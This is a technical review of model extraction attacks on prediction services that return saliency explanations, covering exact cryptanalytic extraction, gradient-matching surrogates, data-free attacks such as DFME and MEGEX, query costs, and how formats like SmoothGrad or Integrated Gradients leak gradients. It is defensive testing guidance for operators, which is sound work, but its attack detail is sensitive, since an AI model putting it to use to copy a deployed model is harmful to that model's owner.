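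The deeper networks in the table are tiny, and the attack assumes a known architecture, unrestricted inputs and 64-bit arithmetic. It also needs much more computation when a hidden layer is wider than the input, which Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov say is true of almost all networks of practical interest. The number of queries stays manageable, but the attacker has to try every combination of signs in the layer, about a million for 20 units and more than 10³⁸ for 128.

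Later work has addressed these restrictions. In 2023, Canales-Martínez, Chávez-Saab and colleagues presented a polynomial-time method, whose running time grows as a power of the network's size instead of exponentially. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues followed with an attack they describe as polynomial-time even when the service returns only labels. Ito, Miura and Todo challenge that description in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025). Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues have studied activations other than ReLU, and *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) removes the need to know the architecture.

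### A service that withholds gradients

Withholding gradients makes exact copying slower but does not prevent it. For the 128-unit network, the constants in Milli and colleagues' proof give about 6,100 queries for the gradient attack, including those used to recover the signs. The two score-only experiments took 1.2 million and 3.0 million queries, roughly 200 and 500 times as many. These ratios are only a rough guide because they compare a calculation with experiments. Under a limit of 1,000 queries a day, the gradient attack would take about six days, while the score-only attacks would take more than three years and more than eight years.

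These attacks also depend on how the service returns its scores. Jagielski and colleagues report that their exact attack fails if the service perturbs the scores, leaves out some classes or returns only the label. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov expect noise or label-only answers to break theirs. Neither attack tries to get around such measures, though, and the label-only work shows that attackers can adapt. Rounding is also in dispute. Abad and colleagues cite Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja, who call output rounding "not a free defense" in the title of their paper. An operator who returns precise scores from a small ReLU network should assume that a patient attacker can recover the network exactly, with or without explanations.

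## Testing with a surrogate trained on gradients

The exact attacks isolate hidden units one at a time, which is impractical for most deep networks. Gradient matching is a cruder method that works on any network the attacker can train. The attacker collects the service's answers and trains a surrogate until both its outputs and its input gradients agree with them. The copy is approximate and comes with no guarantee. Operators can test their own models by running the same attack on them. Most of what is known about the reduction in queries comes from experiments that Milli and colleagues ran on six image classifiers.

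### The joint loss

Training minimises a loss, a number that measures how far the surrogate f̂ is from the target f. For each input x, Milli and colleagues use

ℓ(x) = ‖∇ₓf(x) − ∇ₓf̂(x)‖² + λ · ℓ_M(x)

The first term is the squared distance between the two gradients, which is the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding entries. The second term, ℓ_M, is the prediction loss. Milli and colleagues used the cross-entropy between the two models' outputs, which is smallest when the surrogate's scores equal the target's. The number λ sets how much the predictions count relative to the gradients. An attacker without gradients minimises ℓ_M alone.

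The surrogate needs both loss terms because a gradient leaves out constants. If the service differentiates a logit, adding 5 to that logit for every input would change the predictions but not the gradient. Similarly, a small change to a ReLU unit's bias moves the point where the unit switches, but the slopes on either side stay the same. The prediction loss corrects these errors.

The right λ depends on the units of the input. If pixels run from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, every entry of the gradient is 255 times smaller and the first term is about 65,000 times smaller. Milli and colleagues don't report their λ or training algorithm, so anyone repeating the test has to choose both. An attacker can do this without extra queries by trying several values and checking each surrogate against query answers held back from training.

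Because the loss contains a gradient, the training program has to differentiate twice. It first runs the surrogate on x and backpropagates to the input to get ∇ₓf̂(x). It then compares this with the target's gradient and backpropagates through the whole calculation to find how the mismatch depends on each of the surrogate's weights.

For example, a surrogate with one input and two weights might compute f̂(x) = v·max(a·x, 0), starting from v = 1 and a = 2. At a positive x its slope is v·a = 2. If the service returns a slope of 5, the gradient loss is (5 − 2)² = 9. The loss changes at a rate of −2·(5 − 2)·a = −12 with respect to v and −2·(5 − 2)·v = −6 with respect to a. Subtracting each rate times a step size of 0.05 from its weight gives v = 1.6 and a = 2.3. The slope is now 3.68 and the loss has dropped to 1.74. This update requires the target's slope but not its weights.

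The method comes from ordinary model training. *Sobolev Training for Neural Networks* (Czarnecki, Osindero and colleagues, 2017) proposed it for cases where the developer knows the derivatives of the function to be learned, for example when compressing a large network into a smaller one. The paper showed that standard training software can minimise the method's loss. *Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2018) studied the same idea. The Jacobian is the table of the gradients of all the outputs, with one row per output.

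Matching a full Jacobian takes a lot of computation when there are many outputs. Czarnecki and colleagues therefore combine the outputs into one number using random weights and match its gradient, drawing new weights during training. This saves computing time but not queries, since the attacker still needs all the target's gradients to form the combinations.

### Why a slope constrains the surrogate more than a value

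Suppose the target is f(x) = |x| and the attacker queries it at −1 and 1. Both prediction queries return 1, so a flat surrogate that always outputs 1 fits them but is wrong everywhere else. Gradient queries also return the slopes, −1 and 1, which rule out the flat surrogate. If the attacker knows that the function has only two straight pieces, those pieces must be −x and x, meeting at 0.

Czarnecki and colleagues use the earlier count of unknowns to argue that gradients would reduce the number of points needed by a factor of d + 1 if every linear piece were independent. They warn that this doesn't apply directly to deep ReLU networks, because the pieces share weights and their boundaries move during training, but offer it as an intuition for why fewer points are enough.

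Srinivas and Fleuret explain the advantage in terms of noise. Suppose the attacker adds a small random number of standard deviation σ to every feature and compares the two models there. For one output, the average squared error is approximately

(f(x) − f̂(x))² + σ² · ‖∇ₓf(x) − ∇ₓf̂(x)‖²

In the example, the flat surrogate has no error at x = 1, but its slope is wrong by 1, so adding noise with standard deviation 0.1 to x gives an average squared error of 0.01. Matching the gradient at one point is therefore like matching the outputs at all the points close to it.

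Attackers who receive only scores could instead send many noisy copies of each image and train on the resulting scores, but each copy tests the slope in only one random direction. *Diversity Matters When Learning From Ensembles* (2021) argues that such noise is ineffective for high-dimensional data because most random directions lead away from realistic data.

Training on gradients can also make a surrogate less accurate. Czarnecki and colleagues trained networks to imitate seven standard test functions, and gradients greatly reduced the error on six of them. The exception was Ackley's function, whose surface is covered in small bumps. With few training points, the slope at each point described only the nearest bump, and the network trained on gradients did worse than the one trained on values alone. With enough points, it did better.

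A low training loss is therefore weak evidence that the copy is good. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that some ReLU network can match any chosen values and gradients exactly at any finite set of points, regardless of how it behaves elsewhere. *Global Convergence of Sobolev Training for Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2020) proves that training can find such a fit for the values and a set of directional slopes, provided that the network has two layers and enough width, and that the inputs are not too close together. The surrogate has to be tested on inputs that the attacker never sent.

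### Results on six target models

Milli and colleagues trained their targets on 50,000 MNIST images or 40,000 CIFAR-10 images. The attacker had another 10,000 unlabeled images from the same data set and chose at random which to send. The surrogate had the same architecture as the target. They measured its accuracy on a further 10,000 images.

The MNIST targets were a one-layer network (a ten-class logistic regression), a two-layer ReLU network and a small convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole image. The CIFAR-10 targets were a convolutional network of the same design and two deeper networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18.

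| Target | What the surrogate achieved | Reduction in queries |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one layer | The target's own accuracy after one gradient query | about 1,000 times |
| MNIST, two layers | A reconstruction of the target | about 100 times |
| MNIST, convolutional | 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries or 1,000 prediction queries | 100 times |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | A reconstruction after 100 gradient queries or 10,000 prediction queries | at least 100 times |
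| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 75% accuracy | about 10 times |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 75% accuracy | about 10 times |

These figures are rounded. The thousandfold saving reported for the one-layer network is the 784-to-one ratio described earlier, and the other ratios may be just as approximate.

The relative saving seems to depend more on the model than on the task. The convolutional network needed ten times as many queries on CIFAR-10 as on MNIST, both with and without gradients, so gradients reduced the number of queries about 100-fold on both tasks. For the deeper networks on CIFAR-10, the reduction was only about tenfold, less than the sixteenfold saving that Jagielski and colleagues achieved without gradients.

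There are at least two possible reasons why deeper networks gain less. A deep network may have many small linear regions, so each slope is valid only very close to its input, as with Ackley's function. The gradient loss may also be hard to minimise. When Srinivas and Fleuret added it to a related training method for deep networks, training couldn't reduce it at all. They suspected that the training signal fades when it passes backwards through many layers a second time. They then matched the gradients of internal layers, and the mismatch fell by 26% for the shallowest layer they tried but by only 1% for the deepest. An attacker can't use this workaround, because the service returns gradients only for its final outputs. Milli and colleagues don't report how closely their surrogates matched the gradients, so we can't tell from their results which reason applies.

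Srinivas and Fleuret also found much smaller savings in a setting close to extraction. They trained a nine-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, then trained a four-layer network to imitate it without using the true labels. The table shows the smaller network's accuracy on test images.

| Images per class | 1 | 5 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
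| Outputs only | 10.7% | 28.6% | 33.6% | 45.7% | 50.2% | 56.6% |
| Outputs and gradients | 13.1% | 33.3% | 38.2% | 47.8% | 50.1% | 51.3% |

With gradients, five images per class gave about the same accuracy as ten without them, only a twofold saving in queries. The advantage disappeared by 100 images per class, and with the full data set the gradients reduced accuracy by five points. An attacker could avoid that loss by giving the gradients less weight as the number of queries grows. The experiment differs from those of Milli and colleagues in several ways, including that the surrogate was smaller than the target and was trained on the gradient of only one output per image to save computation. It still shows that gradients do not always reduce the number of queries by a factor of ten or a hundred.

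### A surrogate with the wrong architecture

An attacker may not know what kind of network the service uses. Milli and colleagues repeated the test with surrogates that were a different kind of network from the target and found that gradients helped more when the surrogate was more complex than the target.

| Target | Surrogate | Effect of gradients |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one layer | Two layers | About 100 times fewer queries |
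| MNIST, two layers | One layer | About 10 times fewer queries at first |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | VGG11 | About 10 times fewer queries |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | ResNet-18 | Very little gain |

On MNIST, a convolutional surrogate also copied the two-layer network much better than a two-layer surrogate copied the convolutional one.

Each logit of the one-layer surrogate has the same gradient at every input, so the surrogate can't reproduce a target whose gradients differ between regions, no matter how many gradients the attacker collects.

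The VGG11 result is harder to explain. Milli and colleagues say it is unclear which of the two deep networks is more complex. ResNet-18 can evidently learn from gradients, because using them cut the number of queries tenfold when it copied another ResNet-18. VGG11 can also be copied with gradients, since a VGG11 surrogate achieved a similar reduction. Only the combination of a ResNet-18 surrogate and a VGG11 target failed, and nobody knows how common such failures are.

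An operator shouldn't rely on keeping the architecture secret. The attacker can train several surrogates with different architectures on the same stored answers and keep the one that best predicts a few held-back answers. A wrong first guess therefore requires more computing time but no more queries.

### Random noise in place of images

Milli and colleagues also tested an attacker who doesn't know what the target's data look like and sends random noise, with each pixel drawn from a normal distribution. When the target was a convolutional network trained on MNIST, the surrogate reached 84% accuracy with 10 gradient queries and 71% with 10,000 prediction queries. For the CIFAR-10 one, it reached 50% with 10 gradient queries and 11% with 10,000 prediction queries, barely better than guessing among ten classes. On the deeper CIFAR-10 networks, both attacks did so badly that the comparison is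 hard to interpret.

The gap is therefore wider with noise than with real images. Milli and colleagues report a saving of at least a thousandfold for both the two-layer and the convolutional network on MNIST. But the saving is capped at d + 1, as derived earlier, or 785 for an MNIST image, so the prediction-only attack can't have been the best available. With sufficiently precise scores, an attacker could estimate ten gradients by finite differences, using 7,850 prediction queries if no step crosses a region boundary. Training on those gradients should give about 84% accuracy, more than the 71% from 10,000 separate noise images. For attackers without real images, much of the explanation's apparent value comes from comparing it with a weak method.

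Finite differences would waste queries if the attacker had real images. Estimating ten gradients would still take 7,850 prediction queries, while ordinary training reached the same 95% accuracy with 1,000. Attackers without data can also generate inputs that work better than random noise, as in *MEGEX* (2021).

The ordinary experiments assume that the attacker has suitable images, which is a large advantage for an attack based on predictions. Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) tested such attacks in *Beyond Labeling Oracles* and found that access to data like the target's mattered more than how the attacker chose queries. They estimate that a random input has a 0.00001% chance of resembling the data of the CIFAR-10 models they studied. They also argue that people often exaggerate the threat of extraction, because an attacker who already has the right data needs the target only to label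 it.

That objection is weaker when the service returns gradients. In Milli and colleagues' tests, the attacker used only 10 MNIST images or 100 CIFAR-10 images to copy the convolutional networks. Gradients therefore reduce both the real data an attacker has to collect and the number of queries.

### Accuracy is not fidelity

All these percentages measure accuracy, not fidelity. The two measures are close when the target and the surrogate are both highly accurate. If a target is right on 99% of test images and its surrogate on 95%, they agree on 94% to 96% of them. If the target is right on 90% and the surrogate on 75%, the range is 65% to 85%. The 75% results for VGG11 and ResNet-18 therefore leave fidelity uncertain, and they don't show how many queries a better copy would need.

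There is some evidence that gradients also improve fidelity. Czarnecki and colleagues trained small networks to imitate agents that played three Atari games, and measured how often the small network chose the same action as the original on recorded game states it hadn't seen in training. Adding gradients improved agreement in every setting, though only slightly on Pong, where the choice of action usually makes no difference. The researchers owned the networks and chose which gradients to compute. Operators who repeat the extraction test should record agreement directly, which takes no extra work because they can run the target on every test image.

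### How many gradients one query returned

A ten-class model has ten gradients per input, but Milli and colleagues don't say, in the paper or its appendices, whether a query returned all ten or only one.

The one-layer surrogate matched the target's accuracy after one query, which suggests that the query returned the gradients of all ten classes. If the service returned only the winning class's gradient, an exact copy of that network would take nine queries, as shown earlier.

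If so, "10 gradient queries" describes a large disclosure. Ten scores and ten gradients make 7,850 numbers per MNIST image, or 78,500 for the ten queries. The 1,000 prediction queries returned only 10,000 numbers, assuming each returned all the scores. (Milli and colleagues define their prediction loss on the model's outputs, which points to scores, although Oksuz and colleagues describe the comparison as one with label queries. If the service returned only labels, part of the saving came from adding scores.)

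A service that explains only the winning class would return about a tenth as much per query. No one has measured how far this would reduce the hundredfold saving. The closest evidence is Srinivas and Fleuret's one-output experiment, which found a twofold saving, but it differs in too many other ways to serve as an estimate. An operator should test with exactly the fields the service returns.

### Larger and newer models

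The targets were small by today's standards. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, while many image models now have hundreds of millions, and CIFAR-10 images are only 32 by 32 pixels. The saving in queries fell from a thousandfold to tenfold as the targets became more complex, but six models are too few to tell whether that trend would continue with larger ones. Larger images could help the attacker, because each gradient would contain more numbers.

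No one appears to have replicated these results on larger or newer architectures, including in work from 2025 and 2026. Oksuz and colleagues searched the literature up to August 2, 2026, and only two of the 13 extraction studies they reviewed use raw gradients. These are the study by Milli and colleagues and *MEGEX*, whose largest target is a ResNet-34. *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites the same two studies for gradient explanations, but tests other kinds of explanation on tabular data. Operators have no published query count for judging how well gradient matching works against a vision transformer, a newer type of image model, or against any classifier with hundreds of millions of weights.

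## Testing against an attacker who has no data

An attacker without real images can do better than random noise by training a second network, the generator, to produce its queries. This is called data-free extraction, and it matters most for models trained on data that outsiders can't collect. It typically takes millions of queries. An input gradient can reduce that number, but probably by less than the best-known result suggests.

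### How the generator finds useful queries

Two prediction-only attacks from 2020 set the pattern. Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Free Model Extraction*, called theirs DFME, and Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2020), in *MAZE*, developed a similar one at about the same time. Both repeat the following steps until the query budget runs out:

1. The generator turns a list of random numbers z into an image x = G(z).
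2. The attacker sends x to the service, runs the surrogate on the same image and computes a loss that measures how far the two answers differ.
3. The attacker adjusts the generator's weights to increase the loss.
4. The attacker generates new images, sends them to the service and adjusts the surrogate's weights to reduce the loss.

The generator is therefore trained to produce inputs that the surrogate still gets wrong. Once the surrogate has learned them, the generator has to produce others. It isn't trained to imitate real photographs, and Truong and colleagues saw no resemblance between its images and the target's training data. In both attacks, each round has one generator step and five surrogate steps. MAZE also stores old answers and retrains the surrogate on them so it doesn't forget what it learned earlier. This raised accuracy by 7.3% on average without extra queries.

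DFME's loss adds up the absolute differences between the target's logits and the surrogate's. The service returns scores, so the attacker must estimate the logits by taking the logarithm of each score and subtracting the average of the logarithms. For the earlier scores of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, this gives about 1, 0 and −1. The true logits were 2, 1 and 0, so each estimate is about 1 too low. In the networks that Truong and colleagues checked, the logits averaged almost zero, which made this error negligible. When the average was not subtracted, the surrogate's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88.1% to 73.2%. This estimate requires every class's score and fails if rounding turns a small score into zero.

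### Why the generator needs the target's gradient

The surrogate step is ordinary training, because the target's answer stays the same when the surrogate's weights change. The generator step is harder. Changing the generator's weights θ changes the image, which changes both models' answers. By the chain rule,

∇_θ L = ∇ₓL · ∂x/∂θ

The attacker owns the generator and can compute the second factor by backpropagation. For DFME's loss, the first factor is

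∇ₓL = Σ_k sign(v_k − s_k) · (∇ₓv_k − ∇ₓs_k)

where v_k and s_k are the target's and the surrogate's logits for class k. The attacker knows everything here except ∇ₓv_k, the target's input gradients.

Suppose an image has one pixel and the generator computes x = θz, with θ = 1 and z = 2. At x = 2, the target returns 7 and has a slope of 5, while the surrogate returns 6 and has a slope of 2. The loss is 7 − 6 = 1. It grows at a rate of 5 − 2 = 3 as x increases, and therefore at 3 × 2 = 6 as θ increases, so the attacker should raise θ. If the target's slope were 1 instead of 5, the rate would be (1 − 2) × 2 = −2, and the attacker should lower θ. The attacker can't determine which case applies from the output 7 alone.

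DFME and MAZE estimate the missing information with extra queries. They move the image a small distance ε in a random direction u, query it again and see how much the loss changes:

∇ₓL ≈ d · (L(x + εu) − L(x)) / ε · u

Averaging over m random directions takes m + 1 queries. DFME uses one direction and MAZE uses ten.

These estimates are rough. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and a random direction in that many dimensions is almost at right angles to the true gradient. The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the gradient is typically about 0.02 with one direction and 0.06 with ten, where 1 means perfect alignment. Measuring the gradient one feature at a time would take 3,073 queries per image, which Truong and colleagues considered too many.

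A rough estimate is still useful because moving a short way along it increases the loss. When Truong and colleagues reversed the estimate at random half the time, the surrogate never exceeded 20% accuracy. Using more directions to compute the estimate didn't clearly help. DFME reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 10.04 million queries with one direction and 20 million with ten. With ten directions, each round used more queries, but training took only about an eighth fewer rounds (about 4,900 instead of 5,600).

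### Reading the gradient from the explanation

In 2021, Miura, Hasegawa and Shibahara proposed *MEGEX*, which replaces the estimate with the gradient that the service returns as an explanation. If the service differentiates the scores, the attacker divides each gradient by its score and subtracts the average, just as they would correct the logits. The rest of the attack stays the same, and the surrogate learns only from the target's predictions, not its gradients.

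The generator then receives the same update as if the attacker had the target's weights. In October 2022, Miura, Shibahara and Yanai published a Japanese follow-up to *MEGEX* that included an attacker with full access to the target as a control. On CIFAR-10, this attacker and the one with explanations both obtained accurate surrogates early in the attack. An operator can therefore simulate MEGEX offline by letting the generator backpropagate through the target. According to the follow-up, Truong and colleagues' public code already has a function for this.

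The number of queries that MEGEX skips follows from the training schedule. Let N_G be the number of generator steps per round and N_C the number of surrogate steps. For each image in a batch, a prediction-only attack uses N_G(m + 1) + N_C queries per round. MEGEX needs only one query for each generator step, so the ratio is

(N_G + N_C) / (N_G(m + 1) + N_C)

With one generator step and five surrogate steps, MEGEX uses 6 queries, DFME uses 7, and MAZE uses 16.

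Compared with DFME, using the explanation therefore saves only one query in seven. If exact gradients trained the generator no better than rough ones, MEGEX would need about 17 million queries to match what DFME achieves with 20 million. Any larger saving has to come from the accuracy of the gradients.

MEGEX uses explanations only in its generator steps, so five of every six queries can be ordinary prediction queries. An operator who counts only queries that return explanations would count only a sixth of the attack's queries.

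### Results on three data sets

The 2021 experiments used a ResNet-34 target and a ResNet-18 surrogate, with five runs. A later version appeared in 2024, and Oksuz and colleagues report its main figures. The table gives the surrogate's accuracy on CIFAR-10 in both versions, and the results Truong and colleagues published for DFME with the same kinds of network.

| Version | Queries | MEGEX | DFME |
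|---|---|---|---|
| MEGEX, 2021 | 1 million | 72.1% | 33.6% |
| MEGEX, 2021 | 10 million | 90.4% | 74.5% |
| MEGEX, 2021 | 20 million | 92.3% | 80.6% |
| MEGEX, 2024 | 2.5 million | 81.13% | not given |
| MEGEX, 2024 | 20 million | 91.61% | 81.13% |
| DFME, 2020 | 10.04 million | not tested | 85% |
| DFME, 2020 | 20 million | not tested | 88.1% |
| DFME, 2020 | 30 million | not tested | 89.9% |

The 2024 version supports the largest claim, that MEGEX needs 2.5 million queries to match the accuracy DFME reaches with 20 million. Skipped queries account for a factor of only 7/6 in this eightfold saving, so more accurate gradients would have to account for the remaining factor of about seven.

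On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, the 2021 version found no difference between the attacks, because the task is easy enough that the generator hardly matters. Truong and colleagues reached 84.1% accuracy on SVHN by sending pure noise. The same approach reached only 10% on CIFAR-10, which is no better than guessing. The 2022 follow-up ran each attack for a million SVHN queries and included an untrained generator. It did about as well as the others, so a better gradient had little to improve.

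The follow-up also tested Fashion-MNIST, with the small LeNet-5 network as both target and surrogate and a budget of five million queries. The untrained generator did worse, but MEGEX and DFME ended with similar accuracy, so DFME's rough gradient estimate was apparently good enough. Fidelity also hardly differed between the methods.

Raw gradients therefore gave a clear advantage only on the hardest of the three data sets. Gradient matching, by contrast, saved the most queries on the simplest targets. Gradient matching trains the surrogate directly on the gradient, while MEGEX only uses the gradient to help choose the next query, which matters less when almost any query is useful.

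### A weak baseline

The eightfold saving depends on how well DFME performs, and DFME did worse in the MEGEX experiments than in its inventors' own. At 20 million queries, Truong and colleagues reported 88.1% for DFME, while the two versions of MEGEX report 80.6% and 81.13%. The reason for the gap is unclear, though Truong and colleagues warn that the attack can be sensitive to its settings.

The query saving is smaller when MEGEX is compared with DFME's original figures. The 2021 version of MEGEX reached 90.4% accuracy with 10 million queries, while the original DFME reached 88.1% with 20 million and 89.9% with 30 million, so the saving is at least two times at 88.1% and three times at 89.9%. At 81%, the saving is at most about four times, because MEGEX needed 2.5 million queries and the original DFME had already passed 85% at 10.04 million. Small differences in training between the papers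 could change these comparisons, but they suggest that an operator should plan for a saving of two to four times on a task like CIFAR-10, not eight.

Kariyappa and colleagues provide a separate check, because they tested their own attack, MAZE, with perfect gradients before MEGEX existed. With reduced query budgets, including 20 million for CIFAR-10, perfect gradients improved accuracy across four data sets by an average of 3.8%. At 30 million queries the difference was negligible. By comparison, the 2021 version of MEGEX gained nearly 12 points on CIFAR-10 at 20 million queries. Part of the discrepancy may come from MAZE's use of ten directions, which gave it better gradient estimates to begin with.

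MAZE is an uncertain benchmark, however. Kariyappa and colleagues reported that it reached 89.85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with estimated gradients and 30 million queries, against a target with 92.26% accuracy. Truong and colleagues tried to reproduce the attack with 20 million queries on their own target and got only 45.6%. They say Kariyappa and colleagues declined to share their code. If the original MAZE result is right, explanations can add little to a good prediction-only attack at large query budgets.

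### Restarts and the choice of loss

Miura, Hasegawa and Shibahara restarted some of their runs. In a real attack, the queries spent on an abandoned run still count against the attacker's query budget, and the attacker has no test images with which to tell that a run is failing. Operators who repeat the experiment should count those queries and report how many runs failed.

They also found that MEGEX failed when they replaced the loss with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Truong and colleagues had a similar problem with DFME, whose accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88.1% to 76.7% when they used the KL divergence.

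The likely cause is that the KL divergence becomes very flat when the two models nearly agree. It is roughly proportional to the square of the gap between them, so if the gap shrinks by a factor of 100, the slope does too, and the generator receives almost no signal. The absolute difference between logits has the same slope for a small gap as for a large one. Exact gradients don't solve this problem, because they are also close to zero when the loss is nearly flat.

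The KL loss sometimes works. MAZE used it throughout, and MEGEX succeeded with it on Fashion-MNIST in the 2022 follow-up. A test attack that fails with one loss is therefore not good evidence that a service is safe.

### What the service has to return

MEGEX assumes that the service returns large explanations. For CIFAR-10, each explanation contains the gradients of all ten scores with respect to 3,072 input values, which is 30,720 numbers in addition to the scores. At 32 bits per number, each explanation takes up about 123 kilobytes. If an attacker made 10 million queries and received explanations for a sixth of them, the explanations would total about 200 gigabytes.

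The formula for ∇ₓL adds the ten gradients with signs that depend on whether the target's logit is above or below the surrogate's, so the attacker needs only that sum. A service that let callers request the gradient of any weighted sum of logits could return it in 3,072 numbers. The attacker would have to send each image twice, first to learn the signs and then to request the gradient.

A service that explains only the predicted class provides one of the ten gradients. The attacker then can't compute ∇ₓL exactly and would have to estimate the other nine or train the generator on a partial signal. The 2022 follow-up didn't test this case, but it found SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients less useful than the raw gradient on CIFAR-10. DMEAE, another data-free attack, uses Grad-CAM or LIME.

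### What millions of queries cost

There is no standard price for a prediction returned with an explanation, so these estimates use Google's 2016 minimum of $0.50 per 1,000 predictions. At that price, MEGEX would cost $1,250 for 2.5 million queries and $5,000 for 10 million, and DFME would cost $10,000 for 20 million. The figures scale with the operator's current price, and each dollar it charges per 1,000 queries adds $10,000 to the cost of a 10-million-query attack.

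Under a limit of 1,000 queries a day, 2.5 million queries would take nearly seven years and 10 million would take 27. An attacker would therefore need many accounts or a much higher limit.

The published query budgets also leave out some queries. Truong and colleagues didn't count those they used to choose settings such as the learning rate, and an attacker facing an unfamiliar model may need several attempts. *Efficient and Effective Model Extraction* (2024) notes that researchers have begun to question whether stealing a model is cheaper than building one.

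Related images can save an attacker far more queries than explanations can. Truong and colleagues copied a CIFAR-10 model using at most 50,000 distinct images from CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs in different classes. Their surrogate reached 93.5% accuracy, more than MEGEX achieved with 20 million queries, although their target was a ResNet-18 and MEGEX's was a ResNet-34. Accuracy fell to 66.6% with house numbers from SVHN and to 37.2% with MNIST digits. The result for CIFAR-100 images also varies, since Kariyappa and colleagues reached only 82.56% with them on a different target. Their own attack, MAZE, needed 2 to 24 times fewer queries when given about 100 of the target's training images.

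An operator should therefore first check whether outsiders can find images similar to the training data. If they can, the operator will learn little from the data-free test about the attack that needs the fewest queries.

### Newer attacks without explanations

Prediction-only attacks have improved since 2020. *CaBaGe* (2024) describes several successors to DFME, including IDEAL, which is designed for low query budgets and sends only the generated images on which the surrogate is most confident. DisGUIDE matters more for this comparison because it trains the generator on disagreement between surrogates instead of between surrogate and target. The attacker owns all the surrogates and can backpropagate through them without sending queries. Training the generator therefore doesn't require the target's gradient, which the explanation supplies in MEGEX.

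Choosing when to stop remains a problem because an attacker with no real data can't tell which version of the surrogate is more accurate. In one example from *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025), the surrogate's accuracy was 51.43% after 7.4 million queries and 74.10% after 8.8 million. The paper proposes MetaDFME, which uses only predictions and is designed to keep accuracy steady during the attack.

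The most recent approach, *DiMEx* (Thesia and Suthar, 2026), starts with a latent diffusion model, an image generator already trained on real pictures to make realistic ones. Thesia and Suthar argue that earlier attacks waste thousands of queries while the generator learns to produce meaningful inputs instead of noise. Their attack doesn't need the target's data, but it relies on a large collection of images someone else gathered, and it should work best when the target's inputs resemble those images.

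These attacks make DFME an outdated baseline for measuring how much explanations help an attacker. Oksuz and colleagues' review includes two data-free attacks that use explanations, MEGEX and DMEAE, but reports results for them only against DFME and DaST, another early attack. Only a comparison on the same target and budget would show whether MEGEX still needs fewer queries than the best prediction-only methods.

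## Checking which kinds of saliency map still help an attacker

Gradient matching and MEGEX both assume that the service returns raw input gradients, but most services either process the gradient to make the map easier to read or compute the map in some other way. An attacker can undo some of this processing with simple arithmetic. Other processing removes information that the attacker has to replace with extra queries or do without.

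### Maps with a value for every pixel

SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input m times and averages the gradients:

SG(x) = (1/m) · Σ ∇ₓf(x + zᵢ)

Each zᵢ is a fresh set of random numbers with standard deviation σ. The SmoothGrad paper suggests a σ of 10% to 20% of the input's range and up to about 50 noisy copies of the input. SmoothGrad keeps the gradient's signs and approximate scale. If all the copies fall in one linear region, a logit's average gradient equals its raw gradient. Otherwise, the average mixes gradients from neighbouring regions.

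Gradient times input is x ⊙ ∇ₓf(x), where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The attacker knows x, so they can divide by it to recover the gradient wherever x is not zero. The black background pixels of an MNIST digit are zero, so the map gives no information about the gradient there, but an attacker who can choose inputs can make the background dark grey instead.

Integrated Gradients (IG) multiplies the distance from a baseline x′ by the average gradient along the way:

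IG(x) = (x − x′) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇ₓf(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

In practice, the server approximates the integral with an average over a fixed number of steps. The result has signs and a meaningful scale, because its entries add up to f(x) − f(x′), apart from the approximation error, but it doesn't give the slope at any single point.

Many services then prepare the map for display. They take absolute values |gⱼ|, often keeping only the largest of a pixel's three colour values, and stretch the result to fit a colour range:

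cⱼ = round(255 · (gⱼ − min) / (max − min))

Absolute values remove the signs. The stretching removes the scale, and the rounding sets small entries to the same value as the minimum.

### Maps of regions

Grad-CAM works from inside a convolutional network. The last convolutional layer produces a stack of small grids A¹, A², …, each recording where in the image the network detected some pattern. For a class with logit y, Grad-CAM averages the gradient of y over each grid to get a weight αₖ, then adds up the weighted grids:

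map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

For a 224 by 224 image, the last convolutional layer of a ResNet produces 7 by 7 feature maps, so a Grad-CAM map contains 49 numbers, which the server enlarges for display. Before Grad-CAM's final ReLU, the 49 values add up to the logit minus its bias. Grad-CAM therefore splits one logit into 49 local contributions and sets the negative ones to zero. The attacker cannot convert these contributions into an input gradient.

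LIME divides the image into regions, hides different combinations of them and runs the model on each altered image. It then fits a linear formula to the scores:

f(z) ≈ c + a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ + … + a_Kz_K

Here zⱼ is 1 if region j is visible and 0 if it is hidden. The fit minimises the squared errors, giving more weight to images close to the original. Suppose an image has two regions, and the model's score is 0.9 with both visible, 0.7 with only the left, 0.3 with only the right and 0.1 with neither. LIME gives the left region a weight of 0.6 and the right a weight of 0.2, with a constant of 0.1. If the service returns all three numbers, the attacker can calculate all four scores from one query. With more regions the formula is usually only approximate, but the attacker can still use it to estimate scores for images they never sent.

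The table shows how much each format returns for one class of a 224 by 224 colour image.

| Format | Numbers returned | Main loss |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 150,528 | None |
| SmoothGrad | 150,528 | Sharp changes between linear regions |
| Gradient times input | 150,528 | Entries where the input is zero |
| Integrated Gradients | 150,528 | The slope at any single point |
| Absolute values | 150,528, or 50,176 with one per pixel | Signs |
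| Map in a colour range | 50,176 whole numbers from 0 to 255 | Scale and small entries |
| Grad-CAM on a ResNet | 49 | Detail within blocks of 32 by 32 pixels, negative contributions |
| LIME with 50 regions | 50, or 51 with the constant | Detail within regions |

### Undoing the processing in a linear model

A linear model with weights (2, −1, 0.5) and no constant has the same gradient everywhere. For an input of (1, 2, 4) and a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients therefore multiplies the weights by the input and returns (2, −2, 2). Dividing this map by the input recovers the weights. Gradient times input returns the same map.

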